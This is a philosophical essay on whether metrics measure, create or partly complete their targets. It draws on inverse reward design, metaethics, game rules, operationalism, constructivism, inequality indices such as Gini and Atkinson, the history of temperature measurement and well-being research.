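Many designers of metrics never define what they are trying to measure. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) say in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* that people who build fairness tests for AI often neglect to spell out what they mean by unfairness. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI evaluation in general.

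### Inverse reward design

If an objective function is only an estimate of what its author wants, a machine could treat it as one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to do this for robots and other automated agents, whose objective functions are called reward functions. Normally an agent maximizes whatever reward function its designer writes. In inverse reward design, the agent treats the written function as evidence about the function the designer intended.

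In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a destination quickly and keep off the grass. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, and tests her reward function on those. When the robot reaches lava, which Alice never considered, her function gives the lava an arbitrary score, and a robot that optimizes the function as written may drive into it.

The method rests on the assumption that a designer tends to write functions that produce good behaviour in the setting she has in mind. Let w stand for the weights Alice really attaches to each type of terrain, v for the weights she writes down, and M for the training environment. Let φ(v) be the average amount of each terrain that the robot crosses in M when it follows v. Then the probability that Alice writes v is

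P(v | w, M) ∝ exp(β w·φ(v))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get w·φ(v), multiply the amount of each terrain by its intended weight and add up the results. This is how good the robot's behaviour really is, by Alice's own standards. The number β represents her skill as a designer, and if it is zero she writes functions at random. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, then gives the probability of each possible intention:

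P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

P(w) is how probable w was before Alice wrote anything, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ(u)) over every function u she could have written. An intention becomes more probable if the function Alice wrote serves it better in training than the alternatives would have.

Suppose she could write only two functions. One sends the robot across 10 squares of dirt, and the other sends it on a shortcut across 6 squares of grass. She writes the first. If she dislikes grass, so that each square of dirt subtracts 1 point and each square of grass subtracts 3, the dirt route is worth −10 to her and the grass route −18. If she is indifferent to grass, so that every square subtracts 1 point, the routes are worth −10 and −6. With β at 0.5, she would choose the dirt route about 98 percent of the time in the first case and about 12 percent of the time in the second. A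 robot that initially assigned the two cases equal probability would now assign a probability of about 89 percent to her disliking grass.

But the robot would have learned nothing about lava. Since neither route crosses any, the weight on lava is always multiplied by zero, and every possible weight fits Alice's choice equally well. *Deep Safety*, a conference report from the Future of Life Institute, explains that the robot has to consider that she might want it to avoid lava, ignore it or seek it out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of possible weights and plan for the worst of them. Some of those weights make lava terrible, so the robot goes around it.

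The clinic road has a similar ambiguity. With only two households, minimizing squared distances and minimizing the longest journey both put the clinic halfway between them. If an authority tested its formula only on pairs of households, the results would give it no evidence about which objective it wanted. The two objectives could put the clinic in different places only if there were a third household.

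Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and 5 percent of each test map was lava. Robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took the written function literally, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when the written function relied on software that sorted every square into a familiar category, because the software could mistake lava for the destination.

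A robot using this method avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as an unexpected pot of gold. The method also works poorly if none of the candidate objectives is close to the real one, and its model of human error leaves out systematic mistakes. It also needs a reference point for judging which case is worst. The researchers tried several, got substantially different results, and used the one that performed best. So even if a robot infers its objective from the one Alice gave it, it needs some rule for acting on its uncertainty, and she never stated one.

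Later researchers tried to get more evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each of several environments, and the method combines them. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues had the machine ask her to compare reward functions, choosing the most informative questions. This substantially outperformed the original method in test environments. But the problem persisted. Neth mentions a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which optimizing a simplified reward model too hard eventually made the real results worse.

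Inverse reward design matters to the debate about metrics mainly as a precise statement of the measurement view. It shows that the view is coherent and can guide a machine's behaviour, but it assumes, without trying to prove, that a true reward function exists. The assumption is easy to accept for lava, since Alice would obviously have objected if asked. *Active Inverse Reward Design* has a harder example, in which she programs an assistant to book flights and forgets to penalize overnight ones. She may well dislike them, but if she has never considered how much money would make up for a night on a plane, a question from the machine might reveal an answer she already had or lead her to make one up.

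### Does knowing the target settle what to do?

Suppose a target does exist and the authority has measured it perfectly. The philosophers Timothy Williamson and Justin Clarke-Doane have recently debated whether that would be enough. In *Good as Usual*, Williamson (2025) argues that values are much like other features of reality and that people can know about them in much the same way.

As part of his case, Williamson replies to Sharon Street, a critic of realism. Street considers a theory on which a community's attitudes determine which property its word "good" refers to. Another community, with different attitudes, could use the word for a different property, and there would be no independent standard for judging whose usage was better. Williamson accepts much of this description but denies that it refutes realism. In a famous thought experiment, people on a distant planet use "water" for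 a liquid that looks like ours but has a different chemical makeup. They are talking about a different substance than we are, but it is still a fact that our water is H₂O. Similarly, both communities could be stating facts when they call things good.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, agrees with all this but thinks it leaves out what matters most. To apply his argument to the clinic, suppose that the authority ought to build at kilometre 5 and knows it. There is also a rival property, which he calls "ought-twin", that could guide action and criticism in the same way but applies to different acts. Suppose that the authority ought-twin to build at kilometre 1, and knows that too. It can only build one clinic, so it still has to decide which property to act on. Pointing out that the authority *ought* to do what it ought to do doesn't help, because it also *ought-twin*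 to do what it ought-twin to do. Clarke-Doane concludes that no knowledge of normative facts (facts about what is good or what people ought to do) can settle what to do.

A realist might answer that "ought" refers to a more natural or fundamental property than its rival. Clarke-Doane replies with an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund. If one community's word "tasty" referred to a chemical element, that would not show that its members had better taste. The realist might instead deny that any rival property exists, but Clarke-Doane says people could still ask whether to be guided by what they ought to do, or only by ordinary facts about who is suffering and who can help.

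The realist's best reply is that concluding that one ought, all things considered, to build at kilometre 5 is the same as settling whether to build there, so no further question remains. On this view, anyone who reaches that conclusion and still wonders what to do is confused or weak-willed. Clarke-Doane calls this perhaps the most fundamental response, and answers it with a dilemma. If "settles" describes a fact, there is a rival relation, "settles-twin", and the same question arises again. If it expresses a commitment, the realist has conceded that a commitment, rather than further knowledge, settles the question.

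This argument may prove too much. The philosopher Sarah McGrath objects that some facts clearly settle a question of this kind, since knowing what will happen settles what to expect. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, denies even this, because it doesn't follow logically from what will happen that we ought to expect it. His position is consistent, but it means that knowing it will rain does not settle whether to expect rain. Few people would take that as a criticism of weather forecasts, so the argument gives no special reason to doubt that a metric can measure value accurately. Clarke-Doane still seems right that deciding ends in an intention, and that forming an intention differs from learning another fact.

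For metrics, this means that whether a metric is accurate and whether to adopt it are separate questions. One metric could perfectly measure how good each site is, and another how "good-twin" it is, and the authority would still have to choose between them. On the realist's account, kilometre 5 was already a good site, so choosing the first metric would only make goodness the authority's goal.

The modest version of the measurement view has the same gap when one party chooses for another. It is a fact about the residents that they want the longest journey to be short, but the authority still has to decide whether to give them what they want. The gap is much smaller for a person choosing for herself, because if a metric measures what she already intends to achieve, she committed to that goal before seeing the score.

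Clarke-Doane also doubts that people need normative knowledge to decide what to do. Someone who sees a drowning child needs to know that the child is drowning and that helping is possible, but not that helping would be good. If this is right, the authority may need accurate figures for who can reach the clinic in an emergency, but no figure for how good each site is.

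## The view that choosing the metric makes the target

Defenders of the constitutive view think people get a target by deciding how to score the options. On the neutral-instrument and measurement views, people already have a target before they choose a metric. Some defenders of the constitutive view compare metrics to the rules of games, others compare them to definitions in science, and a third group argues that values themselves come from a procedure of choice. These arguments don't depend on each other, and some are much better than others.

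### Scoring rules in games

Suppose one long jumper clears 8.0 metres three times, and another clears 8.3 metres once and 7.4 metres twice. The second athlete wins if the longest jump counts, but the first wins, by 8.0 to 7.7, if the average counts. There is no fact about who won apart from the rules, so if the longest jump counts, a spectator can say that the more consistent athlete deserved to win, but not that she did.

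The philosopher Bernard Suits explains why in *The Elements of Sport* (1973). A long-distance runner can cross the finish line first without winning, by cutting across the infield. Suits calls crossing the line first the "pre-lusory" goal (from the Latin for "game") because we can describe it without mentioning any game. Winning is the "lusory" goal, which exists only under the rules. Those rules always forbid the most efficient means to the pre-lusory goal. A boxer could keep his opponent down for a count of ten by shooting him, but that would not win the match. Players accept these restrictions because there would be no game without them.

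So even here, the rules create only part of the result. A camera can show who reached the line first, and the rules make that fact count as winning.

Suits also shows the limits of the comparison with games. He imagines that Smith is travelling from A to C to hear a concert and learns of a rule against going through B. B is not dangerous, so Smith wants the rule abolished. Jones is going the same way but wants to keep the rule, because he is in a race to get from A to C *without* going through B. Suits thinks that outside games, "there is a rule against it" is no justification. The residents of the clinic road are in Smith's position, since they want to see a doctor. If the health authority told the household at kilometre 10 that "best" simply means "smallest total distance", it would be holding them to the rules of a game they had never agreed to play.

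### Concepts defined by their measurement

The physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and all the existing gauges broke down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that he had to invent one new measure after another, which made him wonder what a concept means when nobody can measure it. In *The logic of modern physics*, Bridgman (1927) answered that a concept is nothing more than the operations people use to measure it. On this view, which became known as operationalism, knowing what "length" means is knowing how to find the length of things.

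Bridgman's best example came from Einstein. Physicists had assumed that any two events either happen at the same time or do not. Einstein asked how anyone could tell if the events were far apart. One method is to send a flash of light from each event to the point halfway between them and see whether the flashes arrive together. But observers who are moving relative to each other get different answers. Bridgman concluded that the phrase "absolute time" is meaningless, because every way of measuring time is relative to an observer. If he was right, there was no fact about whether distant events were simultaneous until physicists chose an operation for judging it.

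Bridgman also used speed as an example. A driver could measure her speed using the milestones she passes and the clock on her dashboard. At ordinary speeds, she would get almost the same figure as someone timing her from the roadside. But a fast-moving clock runs slow, so if she were moving at 80 percent of the speed of light by the roadside clock, her own figure would be about 133 percent. Light would have infinite speed by her method. Bridgman thought each definition was natural in some ways and awkward in others. He held that, strictly, two sets of operations define two concepts, and that scientists may use one name for both only if the results agree wherever both methods work.

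In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring took a similar approach to intelligence, a more controversial quantity. "Intelligence is what the tests test," he wrote. He knew that the ordinary word means much more, and wished psychologists had picked a technical term. But he thought any rigorous discussion had to start from their findings that people's scores differ widely, change little when they repeat a test, and roughly agree across tests.

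His definition helped correct exaggerated claims. American army tests had put the average adult's "mental age" at about fourteen, which caused public alarm. Boring replied that one capacity stops growing in adolescence, much as height does, while skill and knowledge presumably keep increasing throughout adulthood. He mentioned competent army surgeons who had scored low.

However, people who use intelligence tests to select recruits or pupils are rarely looking for skill at taking tests. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), the journalist Walter Lippmann warned that people can easily mistake an intelligence test for a measure like a ruler or a pair of scales because its results are numbers. In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* (1922), he showed how ambitious the testers' claims were by imagining a committee of sports experts asked for a one-hour test of every man's true athletic capacity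 for his whole career. The committee could easily do this if it defined athletic capacity as the score on its test, but that definition would not help a coach decide whom to pick.

Boring did not keep to his own definition of intelligence as what the tests test, either. He said that no test measures pure intelligence, because each one also measures some special ability such as arithmetic, and that tests become "fairly accurate" when a child is about five. Neither remark makes sense under that definition. He seems to have thought that the tests approximate something, and he offered the definition only as a starting point until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it.

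### Values as the outcome of a procedure

Constructivism, a name Rawls introduced to moral theory in 1980, is a view about values rather than measurements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), constructivists hold that if there are truths about what is good or what people ought to do, those truths do not rest on facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. Walden (2015), in *The Euthyphro Dilemma*, describes a version close to Rawls's. People face a practical problem, such as how to organize a society whose members disagree. The problem suggests a suitable procedure for solving it, and the just solution *is* whatever that procedure produces. Rawls's procedure is the "original position", in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their place in it.

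The households on the clinic road could choose a scoring rule in this way, without knowing which house each would live in. If they assumed an equal chance of living in each and wanted the shortest journey on average, they would minimize total distance and put the clinic at kilometre 1. If they mainly wanted to avoid the worst outcome, as Rawls thought people in the original position would, they would minimize the longest journey and choose kilometre 5. They would not choose the councillor's weights in either case, since his site at kilometre 7 is worse than kilometre 5 on both measures.

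The authority could still adopt the councillor's formula. A constructivist would call that a mistake, because adopting a metric does not make it pass the procedure.

The philosopher Sharon Street relies less on a shared procedure. On her definition, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, something is a reason for a person if that person's judgment that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgments about reasons. Two people with different values can therefore have different reasons, but a person can still choose the wrong metric for herself. Suppose an official picks total distance as her metric but also firmly believes that a plan should take account of how far away the most remote patients are. A colleague points out that her formula would leave the clinic at kilometre 1 even if the distant household lived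 at kilometre 100. If she cares more about remote patients than about the formula, she never had most reason to use total distance, although she chose it freely.

Constructivism is therefore a constitutive view of values, but it usually leads to something like the measurement view of metrics. The procedure, or the person's other commitments, determines the target, which a metric can then capture well or badly. Choosing the metric makes the target only when that choice is the outcome of the procedure, for example if the residents agree on a formula under fair conditions.

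### Wright's four conditions

Crispin Wright's test for whether judgments settle the facts or only track them, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in detail, helps show where the constitutive view is plausible. The test starts by qualifying the earlier statement to say that, if conditions are good, x is F if and only if a suitable judge judges that it is.

Wright puts the good conditions at the front of his statement because creating them can change the facts. Suppose a red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room. When somebody switches on the light to see its colour, it turns green. Her judgment that it is green doesn't show what colour it was in the dark, so the statement covers only cases where the conditions actually hold.

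Judgments determine which things are F only if the statement meets four requirements. *A priority* requires that anyone who understands F can know by reflection alone that the statement is true, as anyone who understands "red" knows that red things look red to normal people in good light. *Substantiality* requires a real description of the good conditions, since "whatever it takes to get the answer right" would make the statement trivial. *Independence* forbids the description from presupposing which things are F, because then something other than the judgments would already have settled that. The *extremal* condition requires that nothing else better explains why the statement meets the other three. Judgments about one's own pain fail this last condition because the better explanation is that people are very good at noticing their pains.

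In chess, an arbiter's judgment that White has won by checkmate does not make it so. She may have overlooked an escape for the king, and anyone can check by going through the legal moves, just as measuring a table can correct a glance at its shape. But the chess authorities' decision settles that checkmate wins the game. If they decided that stalemate, now a draw, would count as a win from next year, it would. Anyone who understands winning at chess knows that the rules in force determine what counts as a win. We can describe how a rule comes into force without presupposing what ought to count as a win, and the authorities had no earlier fact about winning to detect. Wright wrote about judgments rather than decisions, but this decision seems to meet all four conditions.

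A poverty line is partly like this. Once a government has drawn the line, a clerk can check which households fall below it, but whether those households are *poor* is a further question. Suppose the statisticians who drew the line knew what every household earned, ate and paid in rent, and thought hard about it. Someone who understands the word "poor" can still wonder whether they drew it too low, so the a priority condition fails. If we add that the statisticians must have a sound sense of which lives are unacceptably hard, we presuppose which lives those are, and the independence condition fails instead.

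Medical need has a part that resembles shape. If a doctor judges that a patient needs insulin, a blood test can overrule her, and nobody can tell by reflecting on the word "need" that doctors' judgments agree with blood tests. She may also have to see the patient several times, which helps only if the patient's condition stays the same between visits. Wright found the same problem with shape. A person has to look at an object from several angles, so the good conditions have to include that its shape is not changing, which presupposes that it already has one. (He suggests that several people looking at once might avoid this problem.)

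But people need things *for* some purpose. Whether a patient needs an operation that would relieve her pain without lengthening her life depends partly on how much pain relief matters, which can't be determined by a blood test.

Wright's moral example is the judgment that a remark of Jones's was "culpably insensitive". A good judge would need to examine Jones's motives and what he could have foreseen, make no mistakes of fact or logic, and have the right moral principles or sentiments. But whether she has the right ones is itself a moral question, so the independence condition fails. The substantiality condition fails too, because a judge with all the right principles is close to one who gets the answer right by definition.

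A health authority therefore cannot make a site the fairest one just by judging it so, because its judgment would have that effect only if the authority were already fair. The philosopher Simon Blackburn similarly argues that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, that would not make it permissible, and "it just means that everybody has deteriorated". With colour, Wright can answer that the judgments of normal observers *as they actually are* determine what is red, so tomatoes would stay red even if everyone went colour-blind. A defender of the constitutive view could likewise tie the target to what people value now. That would protect the target if people's values later got worse, but it would not help if their present values were bad.

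Wright thinks that comparing moral values to colours or shapes fails to explain them. An object's shape is connected to its size, position and motion, and we can explain roughly how our eyes came to detect it, but he sees nothing comparable for moral qualities. His account therefore doesn't support the measurement view of moral targets either.

Wright's account supports the constitutive view more strongly in the case of intentions. Wright thinks that a person's sincere judgment about what she intends normally settles the matter, unless her conduct suggests that she is deceiving herself. If the members of the health authority conclude after careful thought that they intend to minimize total distance, then that may well be their target. If they then overrule the formula whenever it gives someone a long journey, we have reason to doubt that it is. Their judgment also settles only what they are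 aiming at, not what the residents need or what would be fair to them.

### Can a metric be mistaken?

People often criticize metrics as the wrong ones to use, and they often seem to be right. If choosing a metric makes the target, it is hard to see how anyone could choose the wrong one.

A defender of the constitutive view can accept this consequence for games. The rule that the longest jump wins cannot be an inaccurate measure of winning, but it can still be a bad rule. Suits says that rules that are too loose make a game too easy, while rules that are too tight make it impossible, as when runners must stay on the track but the finish line is off it. He thinks people play games to exercise abilities for which ordinary life offers little or no use, and a badly designed game doesn't let them. This is a good reply, but a defender who makes it concedes that the players wanted a game worth playing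 before anyone wrote the rules.

Constructivists have an even easier answer, since on their view a metric is mistaken if it fails the procedure. But the critic can ask whether the procedure itself is mistaken. For example, if all the councillor's judgments about reasons favoured his own profit, his formula would survive scrutiny by Street's standard, though his neighbours could still object to it.

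Walden takes this worry seriously. He wants morality to be "humane", meaning grounded in human life, but also "aspirational", meaning more than a reflection of what people happen to think. He proposes a procedure that can never be complete. He argues that repeating the same procedure forever would not be enough, because we could still treat the infinite series as one completed whole whose verdict makes things valuable.

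Walden therefore borrows an idea from set theory. Given any set of sets, we can form a new set from those of its members that are not members of themselves. This new set can't belong to the original one. If it did, it would be a member of itself exactly when it was not. So there is no set of all sets. He thinks perspectives are similar. Whatever perspectives we have collected, we can take a further perspective on all of them. For example, a historian may study a king's outlook, and someone else may later study hers. A procedure that must take account of every perspective therefore has no final result, and people can always ask whether the metric it has supported so far is right.

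The argument depends on counting perspectives so finely that a person who reflects on her own outlook has already adopted a new one. It also explains why a metric might turn out to be wrong better than it explains what makes one wrong today, which matters because the authority can't delay building its clinic indefinitely.

Operationalism is the weakest of the three. The philosopher Donald Gillies objects that if a concept means nothing beyond its method of measurement, then the method is automatically valid. An operationalist can still admit that someone misread a dial, and can compare one method with another. But on a strict view the two methods measure different things, and it is unclear why their agreement should matter. *Operationism again* illustrates this with a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly, which might both read 37.

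Later psychologists had a better reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treated operational definitions as provisional statements of which observations they would take as signs of the thing they were studying. This makes it possible to correct a metric, but only because the metric is a sign of something other than itself, as proponents of the measurement view argue. Bridgman later admitted that his claim that meanings are synonymous with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

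The British benefit claimant whose monthly wage the system doubled to £2,000 illustrates a problem with the strict version. If "monthly earnings" meant whatever the system's formula produced, she really did earn £2,000, and an official who changed the formula would be replacing one concept with another rather than correcting an error. The operationalist could say that the payslip defines a second concept of earnings, and that the government should use that one. But the operationalist's reason for preferring it would have to be that the benefit exists to help people on low wages, and that purpose is not a measurement operation.

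## The view that a metric completes a partly settled target

The purpose of Universal Credit was enough to show that a formula that doubled a claimant's monthly wage was wrong, but it doesn't settle every detail of a better formula. If a claimant's earnings vary, officials could assess them over one month, so that she gets help soon after a bad month, or over three, so that her payments stay steady. The aim of helping people on low wages supports either choice.

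On the completion view, people's aims for many targets rule out some metrics and leave several others, so choosing a metric is partly discovery and partly decision. This compromise between the measurement view and the constitutive view is informative only if someone can tell the two parts apart. Economists can do so quite precisely for income inequality.

### Comparing two distributions of income

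Suppose two societies each have three people. In society A they earn £4,000, £13,000 and £13,000 a year, and in society B they earn £6,000, £6,000 and £18,000. Total income is £30,000 in both. A has the poorest person and B has the richest, so it isn't obvious which society is more unequal.

Most economists start from the principle of transfers, which Sattinger (2019) traces to A. C. Pigou and Hugh Dalton. Under this principle, moving some income from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality, as long as the poorer person doesn't end up the richer of the two.

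Two transfers turn A into B. The first moves 2 thousand from one of the people on 13 to the person on 4, which leaves incomes of 6, 11 and 13 and reduces inequality. The second moves 5 thousand from the person on 11 to the person on 13, which increases inequality. Anyone who accepts the principle has to agree about the direction of both changes, but can't use it to tell which change was larger.

The principle does settle other comparisons. In a third society, C, the incomes are 4, 8 and 18. Moving 5 thousand from the richest person to the middle one turns C into A, and instead moving 2 thousand from the middle person to the poorest turns C into B. So C is more unequal than either.

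A Lorenz curve shows all this in one picture by plotting the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10 percent, the poorest 20 percent, and so on. If everyone earns the same, the curve is a straight diagonal line. Otherwise it sags below the diagonal. In A, the poorest third of the population gets 13 percent of the income and the poorest two-thirds get 57 percent. In B, the figures are 20 and 40 percent. B's curve is therefore above A's at one-third of the population and below it at two-thirds, so the two cross. C's figures are 13 and 40 percent, and its curve never rises above either of the others.

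Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, showed why it matters whether Lorenz curves cross. Suppose we judge a distribution by adding up the value of each person's income, and an extra pound is worth less the more a person already has. There are endless ways to specify how much less. If two distributions have the same average income, all of these ways rank the two the same if and only if their Lorenz curves don't cross. Aaberge and sixteen coauthors (2017) credit this paper with transforming how economists think about inequality, although Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas a year earlier.

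### What the parameter means

So economists need more than the principle of transfers to rank A and B. The most familiar metric is the Gini coefficient, which is twice the area between the diagonal and the Lorenz curve. We can also calculate it from the gap between each pair of incomes. In A the gaps are 9, 9 and 0, which add up to 18. In B they are 0, 12 and 12, which add up to 24. We divide each total by the average income times the square of the number of people, which is 90 in both societies, and get 0.20 for A and 0.27 for B. A is less unequal by this metric, and that is a statement of fact, as Mongin says of such comparisons.

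Atkinson proposed a metric that makes the value judgment explicit. His index is the share of total income that a society could give up without being any worse off, if it divided the rest equally. For n people with incomes x₁ to xₙ and an average income of μ, it is

1 − (1/μ) × [(x₁^(1−ε) + … + xₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε))

The parameter ε (epsilon) represents aversion to inequality. When ε is 1, the formula would require dividing by zero, so the geometric mean replaces everything after the multiplication sign. In A, the product of the three incomes is 676, and its cube root is 8.78. By this standard, an income of 8.78 thousand each would be as good as the present distribution, which averages 10 thousand, so the index is 0.12.

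| Society | Incomes | Gini | Atkinson, ε = 1 | Atkinson, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 13, 13 | **0.20** | **0.12** | 0.26 |
| B | 6, 6, 18 | 0.27 | 0.13 | **0.23** |
| C | 4, 8, 18 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

C comes last in every column, as the principle of transfers requires. But A is less unequal than B when ε is 1 and more unequal when ε is 2.

The difference between those two values is ethical. If one person has twice as much income as another, an extra pound for the poorer person counts 2^ε times as much, which is twice as much when ε is 1 and four times as much when ε is 2. Suppose taxes and benefits lose part of each pound they move from the richer person to the poorer one. The transfer is then worth making if more than 50p of each pound arrives when ε is 1, or more than 25p when ε is 2. When ε is zero, everyone's extra pound counts equally, and as ε grows without limit, only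 the poorest person's income matters.

Suppose some officials would make the transfer if 50p arrived but not if only 25p did. Their judgments put ε between 1 and 2. But the ranking of A and B reverses when ε is about 1.4, so to rank them the officials would have to know whether they would make a transfer in which about 38p arrived. They may well have no opinion about that, and any answer they gave if asked would probably be made up on the spot.

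The economist Amartya Sen concluded from cases like this, in *On Economic Inequality* (1973), that our idea of inequality might be incomplete by nature. If so, a metric that ranks every pair of distributions is more precise than the idea behind it. Sen also had doubts about Atkinson's index, because when ε is zero, the index is zero for every distribution, even one in which a single person has everything. That makes sense as a measure of the harm inequality does, if a pound is worth the same to everyone, but it is a strange measure of how unequal the incomes are.

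Like ε, the type of index is an open decision. Araar and Duclos (2001), in *An Atkinson-Gini Family of Social Evaluation Functions*, point out that Atkinson's index expresses aversion to inequality by assuming that extra income is worth less to richer people, while indices of the Gini type weight people by income rank. For three people, using the Gini coefficient amounts to weighting incomes 5, 3 and 1, from poorest to richest, however far apart they are. The Gini family has its own parameter, which is 2 for the ordinary Gini. Raising it to 4 changes the weights to 65, 15 and 1, and B then counts as the less unequal society.

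### Making an end more specific

Officials who settle on ε = 2 have replaced the vague goal of reducing inequality with a more definite one. The philosopher Henry Richardson calls this specification. In *Specifying ends* (1994), he presents it as an alternative both to deducing a decision from a rule and to looking for means to a fixed goal. Specification is possible because our goals are seldom absolute. Someone can want less inequality without being committed to a judgment on every pair of distributions.

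Specification would be arbitrary if every version of the end were equally good. Richardson answers in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), that people should choose the version that fits best with all their other ends. Suppose the officials have also promised that everyone will be able to afford enough food, which costs 5 thousand a year. One person in A has less than that and nobody in B does, so the officials have a reason to choose a metric that gives great weight to the lowest incomes. If they were mainly worried about rich people buying political influence, they would have a reason to prefer a metric that is more sensitive to the highest incomes.

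Richardson thinks this is better than weighing principles against each other by intuition. Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* quotes his objection that such balancing is arbitrary and has no rational grounding. An inequality index does weigh one person's gain against another's, but officials who chose its weights in Richardson's way could explain them by pointing to their other aims.

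The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick would have called this confused, because he held that people can rationally resolve a conflict between two considerations only by appealing to a third that is more general and better supported than both. Richardson replies, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, that people can also revise a general principle in light of a particular judgment. As Garver reports in a review of Richardson's 1994 book, some of our firmest convictions are quite concrete. This seems right for inequality. Most people would be more confident that C is more unequal than A than in any formula, and would reject a formula that implied the opposite.

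Richardson also expects people to keep revising their ends as they learn. Garver gives the example of someone who sets out to become a doctor but finds law school more appealing the more he sees of medicine. In *The Stupidity of the Cost-Benefit Standard* (2000), Richardson argues that to deliberate intelligently, people must be willing and able to revise their aims when they get new information, and that cost-benefit analysis, used as a general standard for public choices, doesn't allow for this.

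That freedom has a drawback. Garver notes that if people can justify an end by reasoning today, they can overturn it by reasoning tomorrow, and that some may prefer to put it beyond argument. With metrics, the danger is more mundane. A government that can choose ε after seeing the figures can report that inequality fell whether the country moved from A to B or from B to A.

The best fit also won't always be unique. If the officials' other ends support ε = 1.3 and ε = 1.5 equally well, more deliberation of the same kind won't help, and they will have to pick one. Richardson accepts that deliberation can end this way. In a passage that Garver quotes, he writes that it is "the sovereign deliberator who declares closure", not some ultimate principle. On the completion view, then, the officials do make a decision, but only after reasons have narrowed the choice.

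### How thermometers and temperature changed together

Physical quantities can be unsettled in this way too. The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang has shown that scientists once faced a similar problem with temperature. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo describes this problem as the question of what people had to stabilize before they could give a number to "how hot" something was.

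A thermometer maker can mark the level of the liquid in a tube at the freezing and boiling points of water and divide the distance between them into a hundred equal steps, but the readings between those points depend on the liquid. According to NYU lecture notes on Chang's book *Inventing Temperature*, when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol one reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly as it gets hotter, a scientist would already need to know the temperature, which would require a thermometer she could trust.

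The ordinary meaning of "hotter" was enough to rule out water as a thermometer fluid. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4°C, so the reading falls as the temperature rises. A water thermometer therefore gives the same reading in melting ice and in water at about 8°C, though anyone could feel the difference by hand. But touch is not sensitive enough to settle the choice between mercury and alcohol.

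In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing the true temperature, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely.

People first judged thermometers by their own sensations, but later they also used thermometers to correct those sensations. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. People learned to trust the thermometer instead. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. In an episode of The HPS Podcast, the presenters explain it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of inquiry to correct that position.

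Scientists chose part of the outcome. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed one absolute scale of temperature in 1848 and a different one in 1854. Both put things in the same order from cold to hot, but intervals that are equal on one are not generally equal on the other, and absolute zero is infinitely far down on the earlier scale. Scientists adopted the later scale, which agrees closely with air thermometers.

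This history supports the completion view less than it seems to. Both of Thomson's scales rank objects from colder to hotter in the same order, whereas changing ε from 1 to 2 reverses the order of A and B. Scientists using many different approaches also converged on temperature, and a realist will say they did so because temperature was there all along. Debates about inequality have not converged in the same way. But people can still do for inequality what Chang describes, and improve the concept and its measure together without being certain of either at the start.

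### Claims that presuppose a value judgment

Research on well-being combines both problems, because researchers have to decide what well-being is while they are finding out what affects it. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Alexandrova calls findings such as "long commutes are associated with lower well-being" mixed claims. A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment about what that variable is. Psychologists have defined well-being as a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions, as satisfaction with one's life, and as flourishing, which includes competence and a sense of meaning. "Inequality shortens lives" is also a mixed claim if the researcher picked her index because she thought it captured what is bad about inequality.

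The definition limits what researchers can find. Alexandrova observes that researchers using a life satisfaction questionnaire could never discover a person who complains constantly but is doing well. If they measured only emotions, they could not discover a tortured artist who is doing well, however enthusiastically she endorsed her life.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted to keep such judgments out of science. He distinguished appraising something by an ideal, which means endorsing the ideal, from merely estimating how far it has the features the ideal calls for. On Alexandrova's reading, scientists would have to rewrite every mixed claim as a conditional, such as "*if* well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes reduce it". This approach applies the neutral-instrument view to research.

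Alexandrova replies that someone still has to choose the "if". Scientists could adopt the ordinary understanding of well-being in the community they study, but its members disagree. They could test every definition, but there are too many, including well-being as knowledge of God. Or they could leave the choice to philosophers or voters, which a follower of Nagel would probably prefer. She objects that value judgments come up throughout a study, not only at the beginning, and that leaving them to others wastes what scientists have learned about values by studying facts. Developmental psychologists, for example, came to regard a secure attachment to a carer as crucial to a child's well-being because they knew what happened to orphans in institutions.

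A critic could say that these psychologists only discovered a cause of something they already valued, such as children growing up happy. That objection applies less easily to Alexandrova's other example. Knowing the consequences of divorce led some researchers to see it as a possible opportunity for personal growth as well as a loss. They then had a reason to study how people coped long afterwards, as well as their shock and loneliness at the time. What the researchers learned changed what they counted as a good or bad result, and therefore which facts they looked for.

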